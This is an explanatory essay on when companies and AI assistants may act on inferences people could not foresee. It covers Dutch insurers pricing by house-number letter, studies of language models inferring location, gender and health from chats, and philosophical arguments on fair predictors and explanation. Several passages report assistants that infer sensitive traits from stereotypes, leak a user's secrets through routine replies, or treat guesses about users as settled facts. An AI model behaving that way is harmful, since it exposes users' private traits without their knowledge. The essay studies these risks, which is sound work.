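# When an AI May Legitimately Act on Inferences People Could Not Anticipate

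## What is an inference people could not anticipate?

An unanticipated inference is a conclusion about someone drawn from facts they had no reason to think would reveal it, or would count for or against them. Insurers, lenders, advertisers and AI assistants can draw such conclusions, and software that searches large datasets for correlations has made them easy to find. Deciding when a company may act on them involves ethics as well as law. A minor dispute over Dutch car insurance shows how the problem arises.

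In 2015 the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, found that a man at number 83A in The Hague paid €105 more than his neighbour at number 83 for the same car insurance, according to DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015). Of the 31 insurers the association compared in the province of Utrecht, 17 took the postcode into account, and three of those (SNS Reaal, BLG Wonen and Vivat) also used the letter after the house number. Van Bekkum (2026), in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on insurance pricing, reports that in 2022 the association still found some customers paying up to €200 a year more than a next-door neighbour of the same age and sex with the same car.

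Insurers estimate what each customer is likely to cost them and set the premium accordingly. They use the letter in the address as a predictor, a recorded fact about a person that is used to estimate a target outcome, in this case a claim on the policy. A letter can hardly cause a collision, so if it predicts claims, it is presumably a proxy, a predictor that stands in for another trait. It is less clear which trait that is. ASR, another insurer, explained that its prices vary along a street when the street has several types of home. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum mentions income and neighbourhood crime as possible links, and adds that customers never hear this explanation and see only the price. SNS Reaal declined to give its reason, citing competition, and Vivat said that it does not release specific information about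 its pricing factors because competitors would be interested. Whatever the link, the man at 83A pays an extra €105, regardless of how he drives, because of an actuarial inference, a judgement about one person based on how often an outcome occurs among people who share some of his traits.

### What a person may fail to foresee

Sometimes people do not know that a fact matters. The man at 83A had to give his address to get a policy, and he may have known that car theft varies by district, but he had no reason to think that the letter A mattered. Other predictors are data that people hardly know they are giving away. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, lists mouse movements on a website, web history and single pixels in a picture among the features that software can use to sort people, and notes that such groupings inform decisions on loans and job applications.

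In other cases, people know that a fact is being used but cannot tell what it indicates. Van Bekkum imagines a car insurer that charges more for cars of a certain colour. The colour matches the houses in some cities, which makes the car harder to see in certain light. The link to accidents is therefore real, and the insurer understands it. A customer who enters the colour on a form sees the price go up, but no one could work out why from the form alone.

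A person may also know what a fact reveals but not foresee who will use the conclusion, or for what. Van Bekkum notes that insurers could estimate a customer's age from selfies. Someone who posts a selfie for her friends knows that it shows roughly how old she is, but she has no reason to think a life insurer might use it to estimate her age.

These kinds of ignorance need different remedies. Once the newspapers had reported the Consumentenbond's findings, a resident of 83A could know that the letter counted, but he still could not learn what it showed. An explanation from the insurer would have told him that, but it would not have kept the same conclusion from reaching a lender.

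The standard is what a person had reason to expect, which may differ from what they happened to guess. A smoker who never considered that smoking affects life insurance cannot complain that the inference was unforeseeable, since insurers have asked about smoking for generations. Being able to anticipate an inference is also different from being able to change the fact it is based on. Nobody can change their age, yet insurers ask for it openly and most applicants can guess why. The owner of the badly coloured car could have bought a different one, but she didn't know the colour mattered.

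### Accurate, lawful and still hard to foresee

A predictor can seem strange and still be accurate, as in a case Van Bekkum describes. A Dutch life insurer that sold policies online wanted to charge more to people likely to die early. Poorer people in the Netherlands die years earlier on average than richer people, and income correlates with postcode, so the insurer charged more in poorer postcodes, as well as considering age, smoking and health. It asked the national non-discrimination regulator whether this was legal. Experts the regulator consulted confirmed that postcode and income predict life expectancy well, and the regulator approved the pricing because Dutch non-discrimination law does not protect income or financial status. A buyer typing in a postcode had little reason to expect the insurer to treat it as a sign of low income, and low income as a sign of early death. Outsiders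 cannot check the house-number letter in the same way, because the insurers did not share their evidence.

Unlawful discrimination is a separate problem, though the two can overlap. Under EU law, a company discriminates directly when it treats someone worse on a protected ground such as ethnicity, and indirectly when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. For insurance, the EU's directives protect only gender and ethnicity, although many member states go further. Another Dutch insurer refused home insurance to people living in caravans, and the regulator ruled this direct ethnic discrimination because the exclusion affected all Roma. Living in a caravan worked as a proxy for ethnicity. Van Bekkum suspects that the insurer may not have foreseen this. The people in the caravans would not have found it especially puzzling that a home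 insurer considered what kind of home they had.

Many odd predictors are not proxies for any protected group. Wachter notes that companies already use groups such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens" for advertising or pricing. If such a group correlates with ethnicity or sex, the law can treat it as a proxy. Otherwise its members have no claim under discrimination law, however arbitrary the treatment seems to them. In *Discrimination and AI in insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) reach the same view of most of the pricing practices they presented to a Dutch survey panel, including pricing by the letter in a house number, which respondents rated among the least fair. Van Bekkum calls treatment that feels unfair but does not break discrimination law "unfair differentiation". This category is broader than unanticipated inference because it also includes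 prices that people cannot influence, prices that most burden the poor, and products that only certain groups can buy.

An inference differs from a data leak, in which a recorded fact reaches someone who should not have it. A company can use data it holds properly to infer something that may never have been recorded anywhere, so keeping the records secure does not prevent the inference.

### Memory and inference

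The same distinction matters for AI assistants, where people easily confuse the two. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) separate what an assistant such as ChatGPT remembers about its users from what it can conclude about them. They define memory as a store of facts taken from earlier conversations, verbatim or paraphrased, and inference as drawing conclusions that the user never stated.

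Monteiro and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She doesn't describe her position at work, her relationship with her manager, or her health, but a language model can plausibly infer all three. They describe this as two hops. The first extracts explicit facts from the message, such as that the user asked for help with a sick-leave note, and the second infers something further from those facts. In an illustration of their software, the program records that a user woke with a fever again and that she can send a client handoff tonight. It then infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

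The second hop depends mostly on information outside Alice's message. Monteiro and colleagues describe the email and the inferred trait as having low mutual information, which means that one reveals little about the other. The model supplies the rest from general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their managers. Like the man at 83A, Alice knows the fact she handed over but hasn't seen the mass of information about other people that gives it its meaning.

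Several assistants let people read and delete their stored memories, but a list of stored facts may not show what the model would conclude from them. Alice could find the sick-leave email in such a list and have no objection to it, without knowing what the model would conclude from it. Even if she accepted the conclusions too, she might object to who used them. Participants in the study were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using inferences than with the assistant's provider doing so.

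### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A lender has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 50 default. One hundred share an odd trait, such as a habit of filling in forms late at night, which none of them had reason to think a lender would notice. Eight of these 100 default, compared with 42 of the other 900. The last column gives the interest the lender must charge on a one-year loan of €1,000 to break even, assuming for simplicity that a defaulter repays nothing and the lender has no other costs.

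| Group | Borrowers | Default | Repay | Default rate | Break-even interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 100 | 8 | 92 | 8.0% | €86.96 |
| Without the trait | 900 | 42 | 858 | 4.7% | €48.95 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5.0% | €52.63 |

People with the trait default about 1.7 times as often as people without it, so a lender that ignored the trait would discard useful information. But if the lender refuses all 100 people who have it, it avoids 8 defaults and turns away 92 people who would have repaid, or between 11 and 12 for each default avoided. Most defaults would also still happen, since 42 of the 50 defaulters don't have the trait.

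The lender could instead charge people with the trait more rather than refuse them. If it ignores the trait, everyone pays €52.63. If it uses the trait, the 900 people without it each save less than €4, and the 100 with it each pay about €34 more. Both prices are actuarially correct, so none of the 92 people with the trait who repay can point to an error in the arithmetic, even though they pay more because the other eight defaulted.

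The example assumes that the rates hold for future borrowers, but a sample of this size could not establish that. If the trait made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. A real program that tests thousands of traits will therefore find many useless ones that look just as predictive.

### What "legitimate" means

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether the lender may use the trait. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines legitimacy as a relation between the decision-maker, who holds power, and the decision subject, whom the decision is about and who bears its result. Power here means the ability to independently make decisions that affect other people's interests. It is legitimate when it is morally permissible for that decision-maker to hold it over that person.

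Accuracy does not give an AI permission to act on an inference. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of an excellent investor whose friend spends on impulse and likes risky bets. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to manage it. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point about efficiency and fairness, which concern how someone uses power and do not settle who may have it. Public acceptance does not give permission either, because the public can be mistaken. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out.

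Lawfulness is closer to legitimacy, but the two can still differ. Many EU states used to let insurers set different prices for men and women. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that permitted this, with effect from December 2012. The judgment changed what insurers could lawfully do but not the statistics, and anyone who thought the practice wrong in 2013 had the same reasons to think so in 2010.

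Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers the law has already legitimated need no fresh justification, and they say this may cover insurers setting premiums and lenders setting loan terms. An insurer could reasonably rely on this assumption to defend its pricing. But they add that automation can change or enlarge an old power, and that the changed power then needs a new justification. They also accept that a power may come with limits, and that using it beyond those limits is illegitimate. Much of the disagreement over odd predictors is about whether permission to price risk extends to pricing it by anything that correlates with risk, including facts that customers could not have known were relevant.

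Consent fits these cases badly, though it would be the simplest way to extend the permission. People cannot consent to the use of a predictor they have never heard of, and a driver who must have insurance may find that every insurer uses such predictors. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can justify automated decisions at most when little is at stake. They also consider public reason, which requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject, and find it too general to settle detailed questions such as how much bias or risk to accept. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the rules.

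A company acts on an inference when it refuses a customer, as the home insurer refused people in caravans, and also when it sets a price. The neighbour at number 83 is affected too, since his lower premium rests on the same inference. A company also acts when it restricts what someone may have, for example by lowering a credit limit, or passes its conclusion on to an advertiser or another firm. An assistant acts on an inference when it tailors its answers to a trait it has guessed, and this may be the hardest form to notice. A borrower who is refused at least knows that somebody has made a decision, but if Alice's assistant began to steer its advice around an illness she had never mentioned, she would have no other answers to compare it with.

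## Can people tell what a machine will infer about them?

Alice could protect herself if she could predict what a model would infer from her email. Researchers have measured for more than a decade how much software can infer from everyday records, but few have tested whether the people who leave those records can predict the inferences.

### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted people's traits from their Facebook Likes, the clicks with which users show approval of a page, a band or a product. Their 58,466 American volunteers had used a Facebook app that collected their Likes, profile details and, for some, answers to psychological tests and surveys. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, reduced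 the columns to at most 100 broad patterns, and fitted a regression that predicted each trait from those patterns. They then tested it on people they had left out of the fitting.

For traits with two values, the program's score was how often it could tell apart two randomly chosen people, one from each group. It did so for 95% of pairs of Black and white Americans, 93% of pairs of men and women, 88% of pairs of gay and straight men, and 85% of pairs of Democrats and Republicans. For whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21, it scored 60%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the predictors were things nobody would think to hide, such as liking curly fries, which was among the best signs of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the program relied mostly on popular Likes, such as Britney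 Spears, that were each a weak sign.

Despite scoring 88% on pairs, the program would be wrong about most of the men it labelled gay, because only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. On standard statistical assumptions, a program with that score would classify about 80% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men, it would label 34 of the 43 gay men as gay, along with 191 straight men, so about 85% of its "gay" labels would be wrong. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten someone's freedom or even life, whether or not they were correct.

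Their method needed thousands of people whose traits were already known. A language model needs no such dataset, because it can draw on general knowledge from its training. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

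Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models to guess eight attributes from the comments: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers would and took about a 240th of the time. The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that blanked out every place name it detected. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The anonymiser helped most where users had stated an attribute outright and least where a reader had to work it out.

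The researchers set the correct answers by reading the profiles, and kept only the answers they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about traits that humans could work out. A randomly chosen user's profile may reveal less.

### What current models can infer

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, compared a model's guesses about people with what those people reported about themselves. They obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age group, gender and country. They removed every message that a filter flagged as describing the user's own demographics, then asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer those three traits from the rest. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines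 how many members of a group the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. Where it settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of the history. Llama-3.3-70B is far behind the best models of 2026, so these scores probably understate what a determined company could do.

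Its errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and recognised only half of the women, compared with 89% of the men. It treated fluent English as a sign that the user was American, and recognised only 53% of the Pakistani users. It recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A woman in Lahore who asks about Linux may not know that the model will classify her as an American man.

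Personality is harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained classifiers on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. The classifiers beat chance in several cases, most clearly for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection. Accuracy was at most 60%, according to the Euronews report *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three general-purpose models on 555 interviews and concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality.

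AI models can sometimes work out where a photo was taken. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash named the right country for 66% of street views and located 24% of photos from the sharing site Flickr to within a kilometre. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol managed 58% and 17%. Neither model had a database of reference photos to search. Specialised programs do, and the researchers found that these often succeed by matching a photo to others by the same photographer. One of them, GeoRanker, located 25% of the Flickr photos to within a kilometre, but only 12% after the researchers deleted the same photographers' other pictures from its database. Someone who checks a photo for landmarks before posting it may not realise that her earlier holiday pictures can reveal where it was taken.

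An assistant can also leave clues in what it writes for its user. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 950 constructed cases. In each, an assistant had records in its memory that pointed to something sensitive, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, and had to answer a routine request about travel, meals or scheduling. A second model read only the reply and guessed the secret. Under instructions to protect privacy, three leading models named the secret outright in under 1% of cases. Yet in 16% to 25% of cases, at least one of five replies let the second model put the secret among its top three guesses, beyond what it guessed when the assistant had no sensitive records. For example, an assistant writing to a hotel for a user with diabetes might add requests the user did not write, such as a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

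High scores can also come from lucky guesses. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, splits a program's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (share of answers the record supports × share of those the program gets right) + lucky guesses

In a test on sixteen invented companies, giving the most common answer accounted for most of every program's score, and such guessing mattered even more for invented people. This is less of a problem for Zaman and Garimella, who report the score that guessing alone would achieve, and for Huang and colleagues, who subtract it. A guess from base rates reveals nothing from a person's messages, so she couldn't have prevented it by choosing her words better.

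### A test of foresight

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people living in the United States to predict what a model could infer from short texts. Each participant read four texts from a pool of 32, taken from SynthPAI, a set of artificial online comments whose imaginary writers have known traits. For each text, participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues had used. The researchers had chosen texts that each gave away one attribute, but didn't tell participants this.

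Participants scored a point for rating the right attribute "likely" or "very likely". These are two of five possible answers, so random answering would score 0.40 on average. Participants averaged 0.48. Eight percent spotted the right attribute in all four texts, compared with about 3% expected from random answering, so a few participants showed real skill. Another 14% missed it every time, close to the 13% or so expected by chance.

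Results varied by attribute. When a text revealed the writer's location, 67% of participants noticed, and more than 60% noticed when it revealed relationship status. Only 21% noticed when it revealed occupation, well below chance, which suggests that people wrongly believed the texts didn't reveal it. They most often picked age instead. For the other five attributes, between 42% and 50% noticed.

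Participants could raise this score by rating everything as likely, and many overestimated the model. The researchers therefore computed a second score, which gave equal weight to spotting the right attribute and to ruling out the seven wrong ones. The average was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers. That gap overstates how well participants did, because answering "likely" to every question, or "unlikely" to every question, would score 0.50. Frequent chatbot users did no better than occasional ones, and the researchers found no link between scores and age, gender or education.

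Some of the answers scored as correct are debatable. In one text, the writer mentions having finally mastered sorting laundry, and the correct answer is that a reader could infer the writer is single. A participant who found this far-fetched may have judged the evidence well and still been marked wrong. But a company can act on a weak guess as easily as on a strong one, so people who want to foresee how it will treat them need to anticipate its weak guesses too.

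The study differed from ordinary use in other ways. Participants read comments by imaginary strangers, and might judge their own messages better or care more about them. They knew from a practice round that the survey was about hidden inferences, which would have made them more suspicious than they are when asking a chatbot for help. About three-quarters held at least a four-year degree, and over three-quarters used chatbots at least a few times a week. The results may not carry over to other countries, particularly since models misread people in Pakistan and Nigeria in ways an American might never encounter. Each text was very short, whereas an assistant may have months of conversation to work from. Most of these differences suggest that people's foresight in ordinary use is worse than 0.48, though familiarity with their own lives could improve it.

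### Why rewording rarely helps

After each prediction, Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent the inference. Participants succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information in a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that replaces names and other explicit personal details, detected such details in 78% of the texts and blocked the inference in at most 24% of those.

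Participants usually changed the words but kept the meaning. In one text, the writer says that after turning 30 he got more respect from people when "driving them around", and the model inferred that he was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still describes someone who carries passengers, and the model made the same inference. Paraphrasing fails because the clue is in the meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. Abstraction works by making the sentence true of many more people. ChatGPT, for example, wrote that people respected him more when he was "interacting with them", which could describe almost any job.

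An edit has to cover every clue, however. Another text mentions the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" and left the rest. Few famous palaces have such a ghost, and the model still guessed Munich. A participant did better by changing the palace to a local ghost-story spot and the monarch to a man, and by dropping the word "ornate". None of these details identifies Munich on its own, but together they leave few alternatives.

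The researchers classified the methods used in 124 of the rewrites, some of which combined several methods.

| Method | Rewrites using it | Blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 36.5% |
| Omitting the clue | 41 | 63.4% |
| Abstraction | 24 | 66.7% |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 71.4% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58.3% |

The percentages are higher than the overall 28% because the researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures. They are useful for comparing methods, but 14 rewrites are too few to show that ambiguity works better than abstraction. Omission and abstraction also require the writer to find the clue first, so their success may partly reflect the skill of the writers who chose them.

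Participants knew which attribute to hide, but in ordinary use a person must first notice the risk and then remove it. If those two skills were independent, the rates of 48% and 28% would mean that people block about 13% of inferences.

### Consent and the advice to be careful

These results strengthen Stone and Mittelstadt's doubts about consent. Frequent chatbot users predicted no better than others, so a company can't assume that even experienced customers know what their messages reveal. Wang's participants were shown eight named attributes, which is more help than customers would get from a privacy notice that mentions only "inferred characteristics". A notice that named the specific conclusion and its use would be a better basis for consent. Even then, many people would be unable to remove the clue from their message and could only choose whether to send it.

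"Be careful what you share" is reasonable advice about facts that people recognise as sensitive, such as a diagnosis or a home address. It helps much less with inferences from details that seem trivial, such as a liking for curly fries. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) warns people who post under a lasting pseudonym that each extra detail makes it more likely that someone can link the account to their real identity. Posting nothing is a poor solution, since such details are much of what makes online communities worth joining.

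Being cautious is even harder with an assistant that has memory. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 traits taken from a real US census respondent, in 80 sessions with an assistant. When the assistant consulted its memory, it brought up earlier facts and guesses as though they were settled, and users confirmed them or didn't correct them. By the later sessions, its records revealed more about the users than the records of an assistant that didn't consult its memory.

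The simulated users had no good way to respond to the model's guesses. Correcting a wrong guess meant disclosing the true answer, while ignoring it often left the error in the record. Refusing to discuss a subject could be revealing too. When users instructed not to state their traits declined to talk about health insurance or citizenship, the model then tended to guess that they were uninsured or not citizens. People may behave differently from simulated users, but in a pilot with eight human participants, the model also inferred more about each of them when memory was on.

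Kaneko and colleagues had more success changing the assistant. They told it not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm a user's traits unless the user raised them. In the two models they tested, this reduced what the records revealed to about the level without memory, and kept most of the improvement in the answers. Only the provider can apply this instruction for every user, and it doesn't depend on users knowing which of their words reveal their traits.

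## Why does it matter that a person could not see it coming?

People are poor at predicting what a machine will infer about them, but their failure to predict it wrongs them only if they had a claim to be able to. The most developed arguments for such a claim come from criminal law, because most legal thinkers accept that the state may punish people only if they had a fair chance to obey the law. The philosophers Renée Jorgensen and Kate Vredenburgh have applied related ideas to decisions that rely on software.

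### A fair chance to obey

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why the criminal law excuses people who were unconscious, mistaken about what they were doing, or acting under threat. A common answer was that they are not morally guilty. Hart replied that every legal system also punishes acts that morality does not address or that people disagree about morally, such as breaches of a state monopoly on road transport. It can be fair to punish someone who breaks such a rule deliberately, but not someone who breaks it by mistake. He concluded that punishment is fair only if the person broke the law voluntarily, whether or not the act was immoral.

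According to Nayfeld's *Criminal responsibility*, Hart's fuller statement of the rule allows the state to punish only people who broke the law, had certain capacities, and had a fair opportunity to obey. Nayfeld argues that Hart based this rule on liberty and justice, not on its usefulness. If so, the state could not justify punishing people who never had that opportunity just by showing that doing so would deter more crime.

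Hart's excuses concern the person who broke the law. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, also draws on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who asked what laws must be like before anyone can obey them. Fuller gave eight requirements: laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and officials must enforce them as written. Nobody can set out to obey a law that is secret or was passed after they acted.

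### Jorgensen's three conditions

Jorgensen examines the risk scores that American courts and police use. COMPAS, a program that courts in several states consult on bail, sentencing and parole, compares a defendant with past defendants to estimate how likely he is to be arrested again. If 60% of past defendants with the same recorded traits were arrested again, a simple actuarial inference puts his risk at 60%, whatever he intends to do. Critics object that this makes belonging to a statistical group a crime and violates his right to be treated as an individual.

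It is not obvious what that right protects. Jorgensen rejects the idea that it is a right to tailored treatment, since with more data a court could tailor its decision very closely and still judge the man by what other people did. The right could instead require the state to presume people law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen accepts this presumption, but a conviction ends it, so it would not protect a convicted man from a longer sentence based on how often people like him reoffend.

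She proposes that the right is a claim to a fair share of the law's burdens, such as searches, detention and the risk of wrongful conviction, and of its benefits, such as being able to rely on known rules. Her central premise is that one person's crimes do not weaken another person's claim against bearing extra burdens, however much the two have in common. A lower crime rate, even if it is good for a city, does not compensate a man whom the police search every week because men like him have often carried knives. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them.

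On this reading, the right allows the state to make statistical predictions but restricts which predictors it may use. Jorgensen's control condition requires that people can deliberately change the predictor. Race and sex do not meet this condition, and neither do facts that people have little real chance of changing, such as living in a high-crime district or having had a poor education. Her transparency condition requires that people know which predictors the state uses, and roughly how it uses them, so that they can avoid them and press for reform. Under her burdens condition, the state may impose unavoidable extra burdens only if the predictor brings greater benefits to the people who bear them.

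The principle applies even when nobody predicts anything. American courts typically set cash bail at about $10,000, which defendants get back if they appear for trial. Those who cannot pay wait in jail, and half of them have incomes below about $15,000 a year. Jorgensen considers this an unfair distribution of the law's burdens, whether a judge or a risk score sets the bail.

Jorgensen's transparency condition bears most directly on unanticipated inferences. She argues that penalising people because of correlations nobody expected comes close to retroactive law, since a harmless trait starts to count as a sign of crime after people already have it. Suppose police software found that people who had changed their phone number twice in a year were often arrested later. Someone who did so last year could not undo it, even if the police published the finding today.

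One could object that victims are individuals too, and that a person whom a secret predictor would save from an assault also has a claim. Jorgensen replies partly that the law's job is to announce what it requires and hold people to that, which it cannot do through predictors they don't know about. She also points out that the tools predict badly. The news organisation ProPublica found that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS rated highly likely to be arrested for a violent crime were arrested for one. More accurate tools would weaken her point about error, but people would still need to know what the law requires of them.

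Jorgensen concludes that most uses of these tools for bail and street crime fail her conditions, because many of the strongest predictors, such as income, employment and housing, are signs of disadvantage. She is more open to tools that detect financial fraud, where she thinks the objections to secret predictors are much weaker. A single fraud can harm many people, and the suspects are usually well off enough that extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance. So even within criminal law, her case against secrecy depends partly on who bears the burden and how heavy it is.

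### Vredenburgh on informed self-advocacy

Jorgensen is mainly concerned with people's chance to avoid a bad result. Vredenburgh also considers what people need when they cannot avoid it or when the result is a mistake.

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* opens with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. Her real-world example is the Washington, D.C., school system, which used scores from a complex proprietary model in deciding which teachers to fire. Sarah Bax, a math teacher there, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

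Josef K. has no say in the rules, cannot adjust his conduct to them, and cannot get a mistake corrected. Vredenburgh calls the abilities he lacks informed self-advocacy. People need them most in institutions that are hierarchical, meaning some people make rules for others, and non-voluntary, meaning those others cannot realistically stay out. In her account, people have a right when an important and widely shared interest faces a standing threat, protecting it requires limiting what decision-makers may do, and the burden of those limits is tolerable. She argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions.

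Decision-makers would have to tell people the rule they applied, the main reasons for it, and what generally leads to the result people want. For example, a borrower could learn which debt ratio the lender looks at and what tends to help people repay.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants without a lawyer in the family would not have understood the score unless they knew what the test was supposed to measure and why the employer thought it mattered.

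An explanation can be useful without covering every detail. The Australian government's program for detecting welfare overpayments treated each person's income as if it arrived evenly over the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the program sent out mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the general method, claimants could correct mistakes without learning how the program had handled their own files. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide free experts, as welfare offices provide caseworkers, because few people have time to study every system that affects them.

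Her argument covers some predictors that Jorgensen's control condition would exclude. A customer who knows that an insurer uses age, for example, can object to the rule or correct a wrong date of birth. Predictors with no known link to the outcome are harder. If an insurer explained that customers with a letter in their house number claim more often, the man at 83A would still not know what the letter had to do with him. Advice on what generally reduces claims, such as driving carefully, would not remove the surcharge. Knowing the rule would help him most, because he could switch to one of the 28 insurers in the Consumentenbond's comparison that did not use the letter.

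### When would people game a published predictor?

Companies and governments often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published rule, changing the predictor it uses to get a better result without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. If a lender announced that it charged more for applications filled in late at night, borrowers would fill them in during the day. Jorgensen, adapting Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argues that gaming is a real problem only when the predictor is weakly or accidentally tied to the outcome, people can change the predictor, doing so takes little money or effort, and the change leaves the outcome as it was.

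Jorgensen's example is the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which law schools use to predict success in legal study. Applicants know it counts, and many train for it. But practising the test's reasoning problems also improves their reasoning, so even an applicant who cares only about the score becomes a better candidate. She notes separately that it is unfair that some applicants cannot afford the training.

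The same conditions give different answers for the predictors discussed so far.

| Predictor | Weakly tied to the outcome? | Can people change it? | Cheaply? | Outcome unaffected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT score | No | Yes | No | No |
| Car colour that is hard to see | No | Yes | When buying a car | No |
| Letter in a house number | Unknown | Only by moving | No | Unknown |
| Filling in forms late at night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

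If an insurer published the rule about car colour, some drivers would buy more visible cars and have fewer accidents. Hardly anyone would move house to save €105 a year, so insurers cannot justify keeping the house-number letter rule secret by saying customers would game it. SNS Reaal and Vivat cited competition as their reason for secrecy.

Gaming would hurt the lender in the invented example. If all 100 night-time borrowers switched to daytime, the lender would at first charge everyone €48.95 and lose about €3,500 on loans of €1 million. It would then have to charge everyone €52.63, as if it had never used the trait. But most of the people who switched would have repaid anyway, and switching would spare them a surcharge for other people's defaults. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that strategic changes can benefit society when they correct a program's errors or make people more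 deserving of a good result.

The gaming objection still applies most strongly to the predictors that people are least likely to anticipate, because these are often only loosely tied to the outcome. Jorgensen's control condition makes this worse, since a predictor that people can easily change is also easier to game. She replies that a weak predictor is a poor reason to impose serious burdens on anyone. If a trait is only weakly connected with crime, the state cannot claim that it needs to use that trait in secret. This reply has less force against a lender that uses a weak predictor to adjust a price by €34.

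Secrecy can also protect the decision-maker. Cofone and Strandburg's later paper, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), argues that worries about gaming can mask self-serving behaviour, and that duties of disclosure should depend on how accurate the predictors are and on the pattern of their errors. Their earlier article points out that a decision-maker can often publish part of its method safely, or invest in predictors that are harder to game. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses an economic model to show that, when users respond strategically, a firm gains from publishing its algorithm rather than keeping it secret under a broad set of conditions, and in some cases its predictions improve.

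Partial secrecy also creates a market for inside knowledge. *From threat to opportunity* describes paid services that give customers limited information and tools for gaming an algorithm. Like LSAT training, these services favour people who can pay.

### The case against a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a general right to an explanation. They consider several versions of the right, including one to an explanation of a particular decision and one to an explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get what matters than some alternative. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in social and scientific policy. They accept that an explanation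 is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

The Dutch house-number case partly supports this view, since the Consumentenbond discovered the practice without any explanation from the insurers. But comparing prices could not show whether the practice was justified. It is also hard to know how rare the exceptions are, because people who never learn the reason for a decision often cannot tell that it was wrong.

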